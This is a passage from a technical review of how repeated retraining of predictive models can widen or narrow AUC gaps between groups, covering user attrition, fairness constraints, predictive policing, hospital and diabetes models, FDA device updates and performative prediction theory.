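A group's share of the training data matters here only because the groups need different weights. If the best weights for both groups had the same direction, or if the model had separate weights for each group, losing members of group B would not change that group's AUC until too few remained to estimate the weights reliably.

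### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, set out this loop mathematically. They use "representation disparity" for a model that has a low average loss but a high loss for some group because the group is small. Disparity amplification is the worsening of this disparity over time, as high losses drive the group's members away and the developer retrains on whoever is left. In each round, the expected size of a group changes as follows:

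users next round = ν(R) × users this round + new users

Here R is the model's average loss on the group, and ν(R) is the share of the group's users who stay, which falls as R rises.

Two groups of equal size with equal losses might seem safe, since neither has more reason to leave. But Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this balance can be unstable, so that a few chance departures from one group grow into a large imbalance. Rearranged slightly, their condition for instability with K groups is

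ν + s·ρ/K > 1

where s is how steeply retention falls as the loss rises, and ρ measures how strongly the groups' losses respond to a shift in their shares. Formally, ρ is the largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ, where ∇L holds the slopes of the groups' losses with respect to the model's parameters and H is the curvature of the average loss. The term ν is the part of an imbalance that persists because existing users stay. The term s·ρ/K is the part that retraining adds by fitting the larger group better.

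In one of their examples, half of the users want the number −1 and half want 1, and the model has to give everyone the same number. The loss is the squared distance from what a user wants. With equal shares, the best answer is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay is e^(−loss), then ν and s are both 0.37. With ρ = 4, the sum is 0.37 + 0.37 × 4/2 = 1.10, so a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round. Eventually the model serves only one of the groups. If the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best answer jumps to the number the larger group wants, and no retention function can make the balance stable.

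The same reasoning works for AUC in the two-feature example. Suppose groups A and B have equal shares, 82% of users stay each round, and retention changes by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 of AUC. A small imbalance then shrinks by about 10% per round, because new users arrive in equal numbers and the AUC responds only weakly to the shares. For the imbalance to grow, each 0.01 of AUC would have to change retention by more than about 2.2 points. Finding out whether real users are that sensitive would take data, and they are more likely to notice individual mistakes than the quality of a ranking.

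### Training for the worst-served group

Developers often don't know which users belong to which group, so they cannot directly give a small group more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which needs no group labels. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Robust training minimises the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the data within a set limit.

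The limit depends on the smallest group the developer wants to protect. If that group makes up a share α of the data, a limit of (1/α − 1)² on the chi-squared distance, which measures how far the reweighted data depart from the original, allows a reweighting that keeps only that group's data. The robust loss is therefore never lower than the group's own loss. In practice, the developer picks a cutoff, ignores examples with a loss below it, and minimises the average squared amount by which the other losses exceed it. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that no group's share falls below α if the robust loss stays low enough in every round, although they concede that this condition is hard to verify.

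The first test of robust training used simulated data. One classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. Each group gained 1,000 new users per round and lost users in proportion to its error rate. With ordinary training, the classifier was initially accurate on both groups, but in most runs one group shrank and accuracy on it fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With robust training, accuracy on that group stayed at about 80%.

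In the other experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, with between 10% and 90% of the tweets in African-American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in one dialect or the other using one of these systems. The workers then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system.

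The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds. Robust training raised median satisfaction among minority users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and their retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly lower figures for the other group. Comments suggested that people cared more about having slang completed than common words, so the training loss did not fully capture what would make them stay. Nobody in the experiment actually left a service, and the researchers assigned the workers the dialect they typed in.

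These results concern loss, accuracy, satisfaction and retention, not AUC. A lower loss could come from better calibration alone, which would leave a group's AUC unchanged. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the examples it emphasises may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. Robust training can also give extra weight to recording errors, because they can have high losses like those of a neglected minority. For example, a hospital patient who was saved because of a correct alarm would have a high score but a negative label, and therefore a high loss.

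### When fairness constraints drive a group away

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, asked whether common fairness constraints would stop such a loop. They used the same rule for how users leave and join. Everyone has a single score, and in each round the decision maker sets a threshold for each group to minimise total errors, subject to one of four constraints:

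- the same threshold for both groups
- equal false positive rates
- equal shares of people accepted
- equal error rates, which the paper calls equalised loss

Without a constraint, the decision maker would give each group the threshold that minimised errors for that group, and the groups' shares would not matter. A constraint ties the thresholds together, so the decision maker has to compromise, and minimising total errors favours the larger group. A rule intended to treat people equally can therefore create a feedback loop that would not otherwise exist.

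Zhang and colleagues prove that once one group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling until the thresholds settle. This holds whether the groups have the same threshold, equal false positive rates or equal acceptance rates, under some assumptions about the scores and if people leave because of errors. In their simulations, one group often ended up supplying most of the users, sometimes even when fewer of the new arrivals belonged to it.

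Equal error rates prevent the loop in this setting because both groups then lose the same proportion of their members. But achieving equal rates might require a decision maker to make more mistakes with the better-served group. The constraint also has to match the reason people leave. If applicants give up because a lender rejects them, equalising error rates will not necessarily keep them.

A group can leave even faster when decisions also change the people who remain. Zhang and colleagues consider two such changes. In one, positives and negatives within a group leave at different rates, which changes the group's mix. In the other, people who face more errors work to improve their scores. If these changes are slow, the imbalance between the groups grows faster than it would with fixed scores under the same constraint. This comparison does not show that a constraint makes people leave faster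 than another constraint or no constraint would.

A group's share of the training data can change without affecting the AUC gap. If only the thresholds move, each group's AUC stays the same even as one group disappears from the training data. Changing the mix of positives and negatives doesn't alter the AUC either. The gap can change only if people's scores change or the developer fits new weights.

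Zhang and colleagues' formula for the final shares can nevertheless help to judge the two-feature example, where retraining does change the weights:

A's users / B's users = (A's new users / B's new users) × (share of B leaving / share of A leaving)

If 25% of new users belong to group B, its share of all users can settle at 10% only if its members leave three times as often as members of group A. If instead the percentage of each group's users who stay equals the group's AUC, group B's share settles at about 16% and the AUC gap grows from 0.08 to about 0.11. A steady supply of new users can therefore limit how much the gap grows, provided that a reputation for serving group B poorly does not deter its members from joining.

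### Patrols that follow earlier discoveries

A group's share of the training data can change even if nobody leaves. In predictive policing, officers patrol where a model predicts crime, and the crimes they discover become training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, where each colour stands for one of two areas. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the area of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

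If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The police therefore never learn that the rates are the same. If the rates differ, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. This happens even if a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, when allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give the second area 52%.

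Crime reports from residents reduce this effect, because they come even from areas without patrols. If reports and police discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second area 53.6% of patrols. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 30%, the higher-crime area gets 82% of patrols instead of 75%.

Their remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes before retraining. If the police go to one of two areas 90% of the time, the developer drops each crime discovered there with a probability of 90% and each crime discovered in the other with a probability of 10%. The remaining records reflect the crime rates rather than the patrols. The researchers tried this with Oakland, California, records on PredPol, a commercial system that models crimes like earthquakes and their aftershocks. Over a simulated year, PredPol's predictions fluctuated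 wildly without the correction and stayed around the correct shares with it. The method assumes that patrols discover crime in proportion to how much of it occurs. If officers look harder in one area, discarding records at these rates will not remove the bias.

The urn only divides patrols between areas, so it has no AUC. But a police force might also train a model on its arrest records to predict which individuals will offend. A group that lives mostly in the less patrolled area would have fewer records and fewer recorded positives, as group B does in the two-feature example. The heavily patrolled group would have plenty of data but also more arrests.

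### Simulated policing in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers where recorded crimes are densest. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore from January 2019, using the city's real crime records. One version of hot-spot policing used the past month of records, and another used a longer history, starting with a year.

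Each day, the simulation assigned officers to neighbourhoods according to the predictions. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so k officers together detected it with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. The system then added the detected crimes to its data and made the next day's predictions. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and data with or without crimes that residents reported.

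To measure racial fairness, they compared Black and White neighbourhoods' average shares of officers, and their shares of officers relative to crime. They also measured how unevenly the police were spread across all neighbourhoods. On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the fairest method in five of the eight settings when judged by the racial gap in shares of officers, and in six by each of the other two measures. It also detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings, but by the last day hot-spot policing with the longer history detected the most crimes in six of them.

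PredPol's fairness deteriorated in more settings than that of the other methods:

| What worsened over the 300 days | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of data | Hot spots, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality across neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

PredPol's fairness tended to deteriorate fastest, except on racial police share, where hot-spot policing based on one month of data usually changed fastest. PredPol might therefore become the less fair method if a city used it for longer, but the simulation ended too early to tell. Basing hot-spot policing on a longer history slowed its change, probably because each day's detections made up a smaller part of the data.

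The direction of bias depended on which crimes were in the data. With only aggravated assaults, PredPol increasingly concentrated officers in Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, it shifted officers towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were White. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations.

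Semsar and colleagues measured the racial gaps as absolute differences and found that they narrowed only when the trend favoured a different race from the one that had more police at the start. Such a gap could shrink to zero and then widen in the other direction.

The simulation has no baseline without feedback, and the real crime records varied with the seasons, so some of the change may be drift rather than an effect of feedback. Semsar and colleagues also assumed that the records included every crime, that the reporting rate was the same everywhere, and that police presence did not affect crime. The direction of bias is particularly uncertain because the city's records already reflect where police patrolled and which residents reported crimes. The study measured how police were distributed and what share of crimes they detected, not AUC.

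### When more data does not raise a group's AUC

The loop can widen the AUC gap only if losing a group's data lowers the model's AUC for that group. If it does, a natural remedy is to collect more data from the group. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* tested this remedy on intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 patients from the same hospital or another one, or added only the patients of one racial group.

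The change in a group's AUC had no statistically significant relationship with the number of its patients added to the training data. Increasing the group's share of the data did not help either, and choosing hospitals whose patients in that group resembled those at the test hospital also made no significant difference. Results for accuracy were similar, except that for a neural network that processes records in sequence, all three strategies were linked to higher accuracy for Black patients but not for other groups.

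This is weak evidence that more data never helps. Black patients made up 7% of patients at the hospital mentioned earlier, where their AUC fell after every addition, so a test set of 400 would include only about 29 of them. With so few, sampling error could easily hide a real improvement or produce an apparent decline. Adding patients from the same hospital also generally improved accuracy, overall and within groups, though adding another hospital's data often improved it more. The experiments added data once and did not simulate people leaving over several rounds.

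Adding data from another hospital can fail to narrow the gap, because patients with the same demographic label may need different weights at different hospitals. Suppose a hospital in the two-feature example has 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and adds 200 group B patients from another hospital. This raises group B's share from 10% to 25%. If the new patients had the same best direction as the hospital's own group B, the gap would fall from 0.125 to 0.079. But if they had the same best direction as group A, the shared direction would move closer to group A's, and the gap at the original hospital would rise slightly to 0.130.

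More data also does little if the features contain too little information about the group. This may be why giving minority borrowers equal weight in training barely narrowed the AUC gap in Blattner and Nelson's credit model. Such a lender would need better information about each borrower, such as a record of rent payments, rather than data on more borrowers with equally thin credit files.

Adding data with wrong labels can mislead a model. For example, extra arrest records from a heavily patrolled neighbourhood could teach it to predict where the police went rather than who committed crimes.

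## Choosing the data to retrain on, and telling feedback from drift

Developers choose the records for each retraining, and their choice can change the AUC gap even if no earlier model influenced any of those records. Drift can also change the gap. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how patients' characteristics and symptoms changed so abruptly early in the coronavirus pandemic that one sepsis model issued 43% more alerts and staff had to disable it for a time.

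The choice of data alone can have a large effect on the gap. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from one of three US hospitals, then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 X-rays from another. A model trained at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland had an AUC of 0.835 there and 0.645 at a Boston hospital. After fine-tuning on Boston's X-rays, its AUC was 0.691 at the NIH and 0.883 in Boston. The gap of 0.19 between the hospitals had reversed without any feedback. Hospitals are not demographic groups, but the same could happen to a group whose members appear mostly in the older records.

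### Four retraining policies

Developers commonly follow one of four policies:

- no retraining, so that the first model stays in use
- retraining on the last batch of records only
- retraining on a random subset of all past records
- retraining on all past records

The two-feature example shows how the policy affects the gap. Suppose three equal-sized batches arrive, and group B supplies 25% of the first, 5% of the second and 45% of the third, perhaps because a clinic in its neighbourhood closed and later reopened. The model did not cause these changes, so they are drift.

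| Latest batch | Group B's share of it | AUC gap, no retraining | AUC gap, last batch only | AUC gap, all past records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.079 | 0.139 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.079 |

When the model is retrained on only the last batch, the AUC gap first grows by a factor of about 1.8 and then almost vanishes. An auditor who saw only the first two rounds might well suspect a feedback loop. Retraining on all past records makes the swings smaller. A random subset of those records has the same mix of patients on average as the full set, but the model has fewer records to estimate its weights from.

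As with the intensive care data, older records can make a model adapt to drift more slowly, but they may be the only records that no earlier model influenced.

*Time to Fake It* (Das, Böse and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these policies on detectors of faked face images, using 11 datasets in chronological order. Average accuracy stayed close to 99% when the detectors were retrained on all past data, but fell to 46.6% by the fifth dataset when they were retrained on only the latest one. Across the training methods compared, a loss of accuracy usually came with wider disparities between demographic groups, and a group's small share of the data did not fully explain these disparities. The researchers measured accuracy, error rates and the share of images flagged as fake, not AUC. They chose all the datasets in advance, so the detectors' predictions could not feed back into the training data.

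### Six batches of diabetes data

Bilionis and colleagues compared all four policies and measured the AUC gap. They used about 11,300 weekly observations of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, from four public datasets of US clinical trials. A logistic regression predicted which weeks would be high-risk, meaning the participant's blood glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours on more than three occasions.

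The researchers divided each dataset into six chronological batches, with each participant in only one, and retrained the model as the batches arrived. Nobody used the predictions to treat the participants, so differences in the gap came from drift, the choice of training data or chance. The table gives the average absolute AUC gap under each policy.

| Groups compared | No retraining | Last batch only | Random subset | All past records |
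|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Age | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Caregiver's education | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Caregiver's income | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

No policy had the smallest gap in all four rows, and the gap averaged over the rows was between 0.08 and 0.09 under every policy. The overall AUC depended more clearly on the policy. It was 0.64 or 0.65 when the model was retrained on all past records or a random subset, and between 0.59 and 0.62 when it was retrained on only the last batch or not at all.

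These results do not match the paper's description of them. Bilionis and colleagues write that last-batch retraining "consistently amplified subgroup disparities" on two other measures, the differences between groups in true positive rates and in the share of people flagged. That is true for age, where last-batch retraining had the widest differences of the four policies. For education, it did worse than the two policies that use older records but better than no retraining. For income, the four policies were within 0.02 of each other. For sex, last-batch retraining had the narrowest differences, with a difference in true positive rates of 0.13, compared with 0.16 for retraining on all past records and 0.21 for no retraining.

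The AUC gap supports the claim even less. Last-batch retraining and the random subset tied for the widest gap for age, but the widest gap came from using all past records for education and from not retraining for sex and income. The researchers also report larger fluctuations with last-batch retraining. Averages over rounds and datasets would hide these fluctuations, so the researchers may have been referring to individual rounds.

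Chance probably explains many of the differences in the table. Batches averaged about 21 participants, so a comparison between the sexes involved roughly ten people of each sex. If every week were an independent observation and half of the weeks were high-risk, two groups with the same true AUC would still show an average absolute gap of about 0.04. Weeks from the same person resemble each other, so the average gap due to chance must be larger than that.

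Retraining also affected individual predictions unevenly. For 4.2% of older participants but only 1.3% of younger ones, more than a fifth of predictions switched between high and low risk from one model to the next.

### Ten years of surgical patients

Davis and colleagues studied "fairness drift", in which a model's performance changes over time by different amounts in different groups. They used records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained random forests on 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

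One copy of each model stayed unchanged. Another was updated whenever a drift detector found that its calibration had worsened, which happened twice for the mortality model, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. Each update only recalibrated the model, converting its old scores into new probabilities.

| Gap | Without updating | With updating |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Grew | Returned almost to its initial size |
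| Accuracy by sex, death | Grew | Grew less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Grew | Grew about as much |
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Grew | Still grew |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed stable, ending wider than without updating |

Gaps in specificity followed much the same pattern as gaps in accuracy. For readmission, the racial gaps stayed stable even though the model got worse overall.

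The last row of the table is less alarming than it looks, because the calibration gap narrowed without updating only as calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating helped men more than women. The researchers think this is probably because men accounted for about 91% of the operations, so a single correction for everyone mostly fitted them.

The paper's main text reports AUC gaps only for the test patients from 2013, before any drift or updating:

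| Outcome | AUC gap, Black minus White (95% interval) | AUC gap, women minus men (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.048 (−0.005 to 0.094) | 0.023 (−0.218 to 0.122) |
| Readmission | 0.011 (−0.012 to 0.032) | −0.019 (−0.063 to 0.017) |
| Pneumonia | 0.016 (−0.022 to 0.055) | −0.047 (−0.141 to 0.035) |

All six intervals include zero. The interval for deaths among women and men is especially wide because the test set included only about 2,600 women, and probably fewer than 30 of them died.

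Recalibration could hardly have changed the AUC gap, because it reorders patients only if the correction curve slopes downwards somewhere. Retraining with new weights could have affected the gap quite differently, but Davis and colleagues did not test it. No one used their models to guide care, so feedback from these models cannot explain the growing gaps in accuracy.

### When an update adds laboratory results

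An update can also add a new kind of data. In the hospital admission study by Siddappa and colleagues, adding laboratory results pushed admitted patients of every racial group off the alert list if they had no such results. The table gives the share of admitted patients without laboratory results whom each model ranked in the top 20% of all visits, three hours after arrival.

| Group | Retrained on old inputs | Laboratory results added |
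|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21.2% | 4.3% |
| Black | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 19.0% | 5.4% |
| White | 19.6% | 4.7% |
| Other or unknown | 17.5% | 3.7% |

These figures come from 78,475 emergency visits at one hospital. The researchers wrote down their predictions, then repeated the test on 100,000 stays at a second hospital, where the share again fell in every group. Black patients had the largest relative fall, from 14.9% to 1.6%, and were also the least likely to have laboratory results within three hours (62%, compared with 69% of White patients).

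The model had learned that untested patients are less likely to need admission, which is true on average. Its predicted probabilities for them also became more accurate. At the first hospital, the average prediction for untested patients fell from 33.9% to 26.7%, closer to the 22.7% who were admitted. When the researchers replaced the laboratory results with random numbers and gave the model no indication of who had been tested, the untested patients kept their places in the ranking.

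The problem was barely visible in the AUC, which rose from 0.767 to 0.802 overall and fell by only 0.004 among untested patients. But untested patients ranked lower relative to everyone else. The probability that an admitted patient without laboratory results scored above a patient with results who went home fell from 0.636 to 0.532. The study did not report AUC by race, so its results don't establish whether the AUC gap between racial groups changed.

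Reserving the same share of alerts for untested patients as before solved most of the problem. The model then caught 18.7% of the untested patients who were admitted, almost the same share as after plain retraining, and lost little of its overall improvement. But among Black patients, the share recovered only to 11.7%, compared with 14.2% after plain retraining.

Siddappa and colleagues simulated a single update, so none of the effect came from feedback. A hospital that used the list to decide whom to test next could create a feedback loop, because patients who dropped off the list would be more likely to stay untested.

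### Separating drift, updating and feedback

Ordinary drift detectors do not help to find the cause of a change because they react the same way whether or not a model produced it, as Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). Davis, Walsh and Matheny wrote in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) that distinguishing dataset shift from the effects of a model's own interventions still needed research.

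Developers can make the distinction if they have a held-back group, a random sample of patients whom staff treat without seeing the model's scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the held-back patients for testing and use the rest for training.
2. At each round, train a no-feedback model on the held-back training records, following the usual retraining policy.
3. Train a second model in the same way on an equal number of records from patients whose care the deployed model could influence.
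4. Test both models, along with a frozen copy of the first model, on the held-back test patients.

Let F(t) be the frozen model's AUC gap at round t, G₀(t) the gap of the no-feedback model and G(t) the gap of the model trained on model-influenced data. The change since round 0 then splits into three parts:

G(t) − G(0) = [F(t) − G(0)] + [G₀(t) − F(t)] + [G(t) − G₀(t)]

The first bracket is the effect of drift on an unchanged model, the second is the effect of updating, and the third is the effect of feedback. Suppose the gap was 0.05 at the start and is now 0.08 for the frozen model, 0.06 for the no-feedback model and 0.10 for the model trained on model-influenced data. Then drift added 0.03, updating removed 0.02 and feedback added 0.04.

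The models in step 3 need equal numbers of training records because held-back groups are small. If developers compared the no-feedback model with a deployed model trained on twenty times as much data, they could mistake the effect of more data for the effect of feedback.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes such groups as a source of training data. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases and so changes the recorded labels. Women in the held-back group would get no score, and their doctors would follow the best practice available without one. Training on women who had a score but received no aspirin would not be enough, because the score helped to determine who received it.

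The researchers argue that withholding a useful score from some patients, though it seems unethical, can be better than the alternatives, because an outdated or distorted score affects everyone, while withholding the score harms only the group that goes without it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm across N patients grows no faster than N^(2/3), so this limit rises only fourfold when there are eight times as many patients.

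That argument concerns patients as a whole, and measuring an AUC gap between groups takes many more patients. If a hospital holds back 5% of its patients and group B makes up 10% of the total, it needs 100,000 patients to get 500 from group B. Even if the hospital used all 500 for testing, with 50 positives among them and an AUC of about 0.76, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be roughly ±0.08. The hospital could hold back a larger share of group B, but then more of the group's members would go without the score.

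The model can also influence the held-back group. Doctors who have seen thousands of scores may start to treat all patients as the model would. Patients with high scores may take beds or staff time that held-back patients would otherwise have had. In lending, because of selective labels, the lender would have to accept held-back applicants at random, not just decide without the model.

A log of the model's use can reveal some of these problems. For each patient and each model in use, it needs to record the model's version, the score, whether staff saw the score and what they did next. Developers can then check that nobody saw scores for held-back patients, and can find other records that the model did not affect, such as those from a system outage. But a log cannot show what would have happened without the prediction. Patients whose scores prompted action were usually sicker than the rest,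 so comparing the two groups would mix the model's effect with differences between the patients.

Developers can also add small random changes to the predictions. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) describes a simple case in which raising today's prediction by δ raises tomorrow's by βδ. Because the changes are random, neither drift nor patients' characteristics can explain a link between the changes and later predictions, so a β other than zero indicates feedback. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains that larger changes make feedback easier to detect but make the live predictions worse. Developers could estimate β separately in each group, but a difference between groups would not prove that the AUC gap had changed, since feedback can shift a group's scores without reordering them.

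Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and replace some predictions with an arbitrary pattern that switches at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever the pattern assigns them a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. In tests on artificial data without feedback, the method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, despite a significance threshold of 1%. It also detects changes in how common different cases are, not in how well a model ranks them. A few arbitrary predictions might be acceptable in spam filtering, but hardly in the care of hospital patients.

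### How often manufacturers retrain medical devices

Many medical devices have few retrainings to study. Wu and colleagues examined 416 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and their updates up to July 2023. Manufacturers had reported at least one update for 101 of them, usually to add functions, but had reported retraining on new data for only six. Wu and colleagues estimate that manufacturers retrain 1.4% of devices within two years of authorisation. At the time, changing an authorised model generally required a new submission to the FDA.

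The FDA now offers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will carry them out and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the FDA's final guidance of August 2025 does not allow a model to learn freely on its own or a manufacturer to replace the model without restriction.

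Few devices have such plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to 50, more than the 43 found for 2023 to 2025, so the studies must have counted devices or plans differently.

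A manufacturer with a plan may not have retrained its model. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices by June 2026, and manufacturers generally still lock their models after authorisation. A locked model doesn't learn from a hospital's new records, but it can still influence them. If its manufacturer retrains it after several years, the new data may include years of care that the old version influenced.

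Outsiders would struggle to measure any effect on the AUC gap. Public summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients studied for only 26 of the 168 devices from 2024, and their sex for 73. The public summaries of the 34 radiology plans did not state how much drift would trigger retraining.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one update made under a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and its developers had to confirm that it was not inferior to the previous version in any subgroup they checked. A subgroup rule like this guards against a large decline in any one group but does not stop the gap from growing.

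## Conditions under which the gap shrinks

Whether the AUC gap grows or shrinks depends on how much of it survives each retraining and how much new disparity each round adds. A simple formula combines the two:

next gap = ρ × present gap + c

Here ρ is the share of the gap that carries over to the next round, and c is the new disparity. (Hashimoto and colleagues use ρ for a different quantity, which measures how groups' losses respond to their shares of the data.) In the lending example, the lender never saw how group B's tenants would have repaid, so the whole gap of 0.09 carried over and ρ was 1. In a hospital, c might come from false alarms that lead to recorded deaths more often in one group than another.

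Suppose the gap is 0.05 and ρ is 0.8. The table shows what happens with two values of c.

| Round | Gap if c = 0.02 | Gap if c = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.028 |
| Long run | 0.100 | 0.025 |

The gap stops changing when the amount that fades in a round, (1 − ρ) × gap, equals c, the amount added in a round. It therefore settles at c/(1 − ρ), which is five times c when ρ is 0.8. To shrink a gap of 0.05, developers would have to bring c below 0.01 if ρ stayed at 0.8, or bring ρ below 0.6 if c stayed at 0.02.

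A retraining loop can settle at a larger gap than it started with. With c at 0.02, the gap grows by 0.010 in the first round, 0.008 in the second and 0.006 in the third. The gap is on its way to doubling, but an auditor who looked only at the change per round might conclude that the problem was going away. If ρ is 1, the gap grows by c every round. If ρ is above 1, the growth speeds up until the AUCs reach their limits.

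The formula is only an illustration, since ρ and c would vary from round to round in practice. Some of the new disparity could come from chance. If c averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 and ρ stayed at 0.8, the gap would keep fluctuating around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.033.

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models a similar process in programmes, such as colleges, that give the people they select a lasting advantage. The two groups in the model have no underlying differences, yet large disparities can arise by chance, especially in small populations. An accumulated advantage can take a long time to fade, and it takes longer the more the programme matters for people's prospects. If selection slightly favours whichever group is already ahead, the disparity becomes permanent. The model tracks advantage across generations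 of people and does not measure AUC.

### When retraining converges

Much of the theory of feedback loops asks whether repeated retraining ends in a stable model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved that it does if

εβ/γ < 1

The three symbols describe the data and the loss that training minimises:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the datasets that result from using them are at most εd apart. The distance between two datasets is the average distance that records would have to move to turn one into the other.
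- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The higher it is, the more steeply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point. (Earlier, γ stood for clinicians' trust.)

Suppose a hospital could start from either of two models a distance d apart. The resulting datasets differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves by at least γ, its lowest points on the two datasets are at most βεd/γ apart. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.4, a distance of 1 falls to at most 0.4 after one round, 0.16 after two, and less than 0.01 after six. Whenever the factor is below 1, retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point.

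The proof needs all of its assumptions. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and always 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1, because an arbitrarily small change in the prediction can reverse the outcome. In another example, the loss is linear, so it has no curvature, and retraining jumps between the two extreme models however weakly the data respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, restates the theorem and also warns that convergence is not guaranteed if any one assumption fails.

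The neural networks and random forests in the intensive care simulations do not generally meet the theorem's assumptions, so it gives little assurance that retraining them will converge, although it still may. Logistic regression can meet the assumptions if developers add a penalty on large weights, which gives the loss the required curvature.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require εβ/γ to be below one half and show only that the models end up close to the stable model. The number of records needed rises steeply with the number of features. The guarantee does not cover a lender that sees outcomes only for accepted applicants, as Valdrighi and colleagues' example showed.

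Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than using the latest data alone. It also reached the stable model faster in their experiments.

### Why a stable model can leave a gap

Convergence does not guarantee parity, because neither the condition nor the loss refers to demographic groups. The theorem only limits how far the parameters move from one round to the next.

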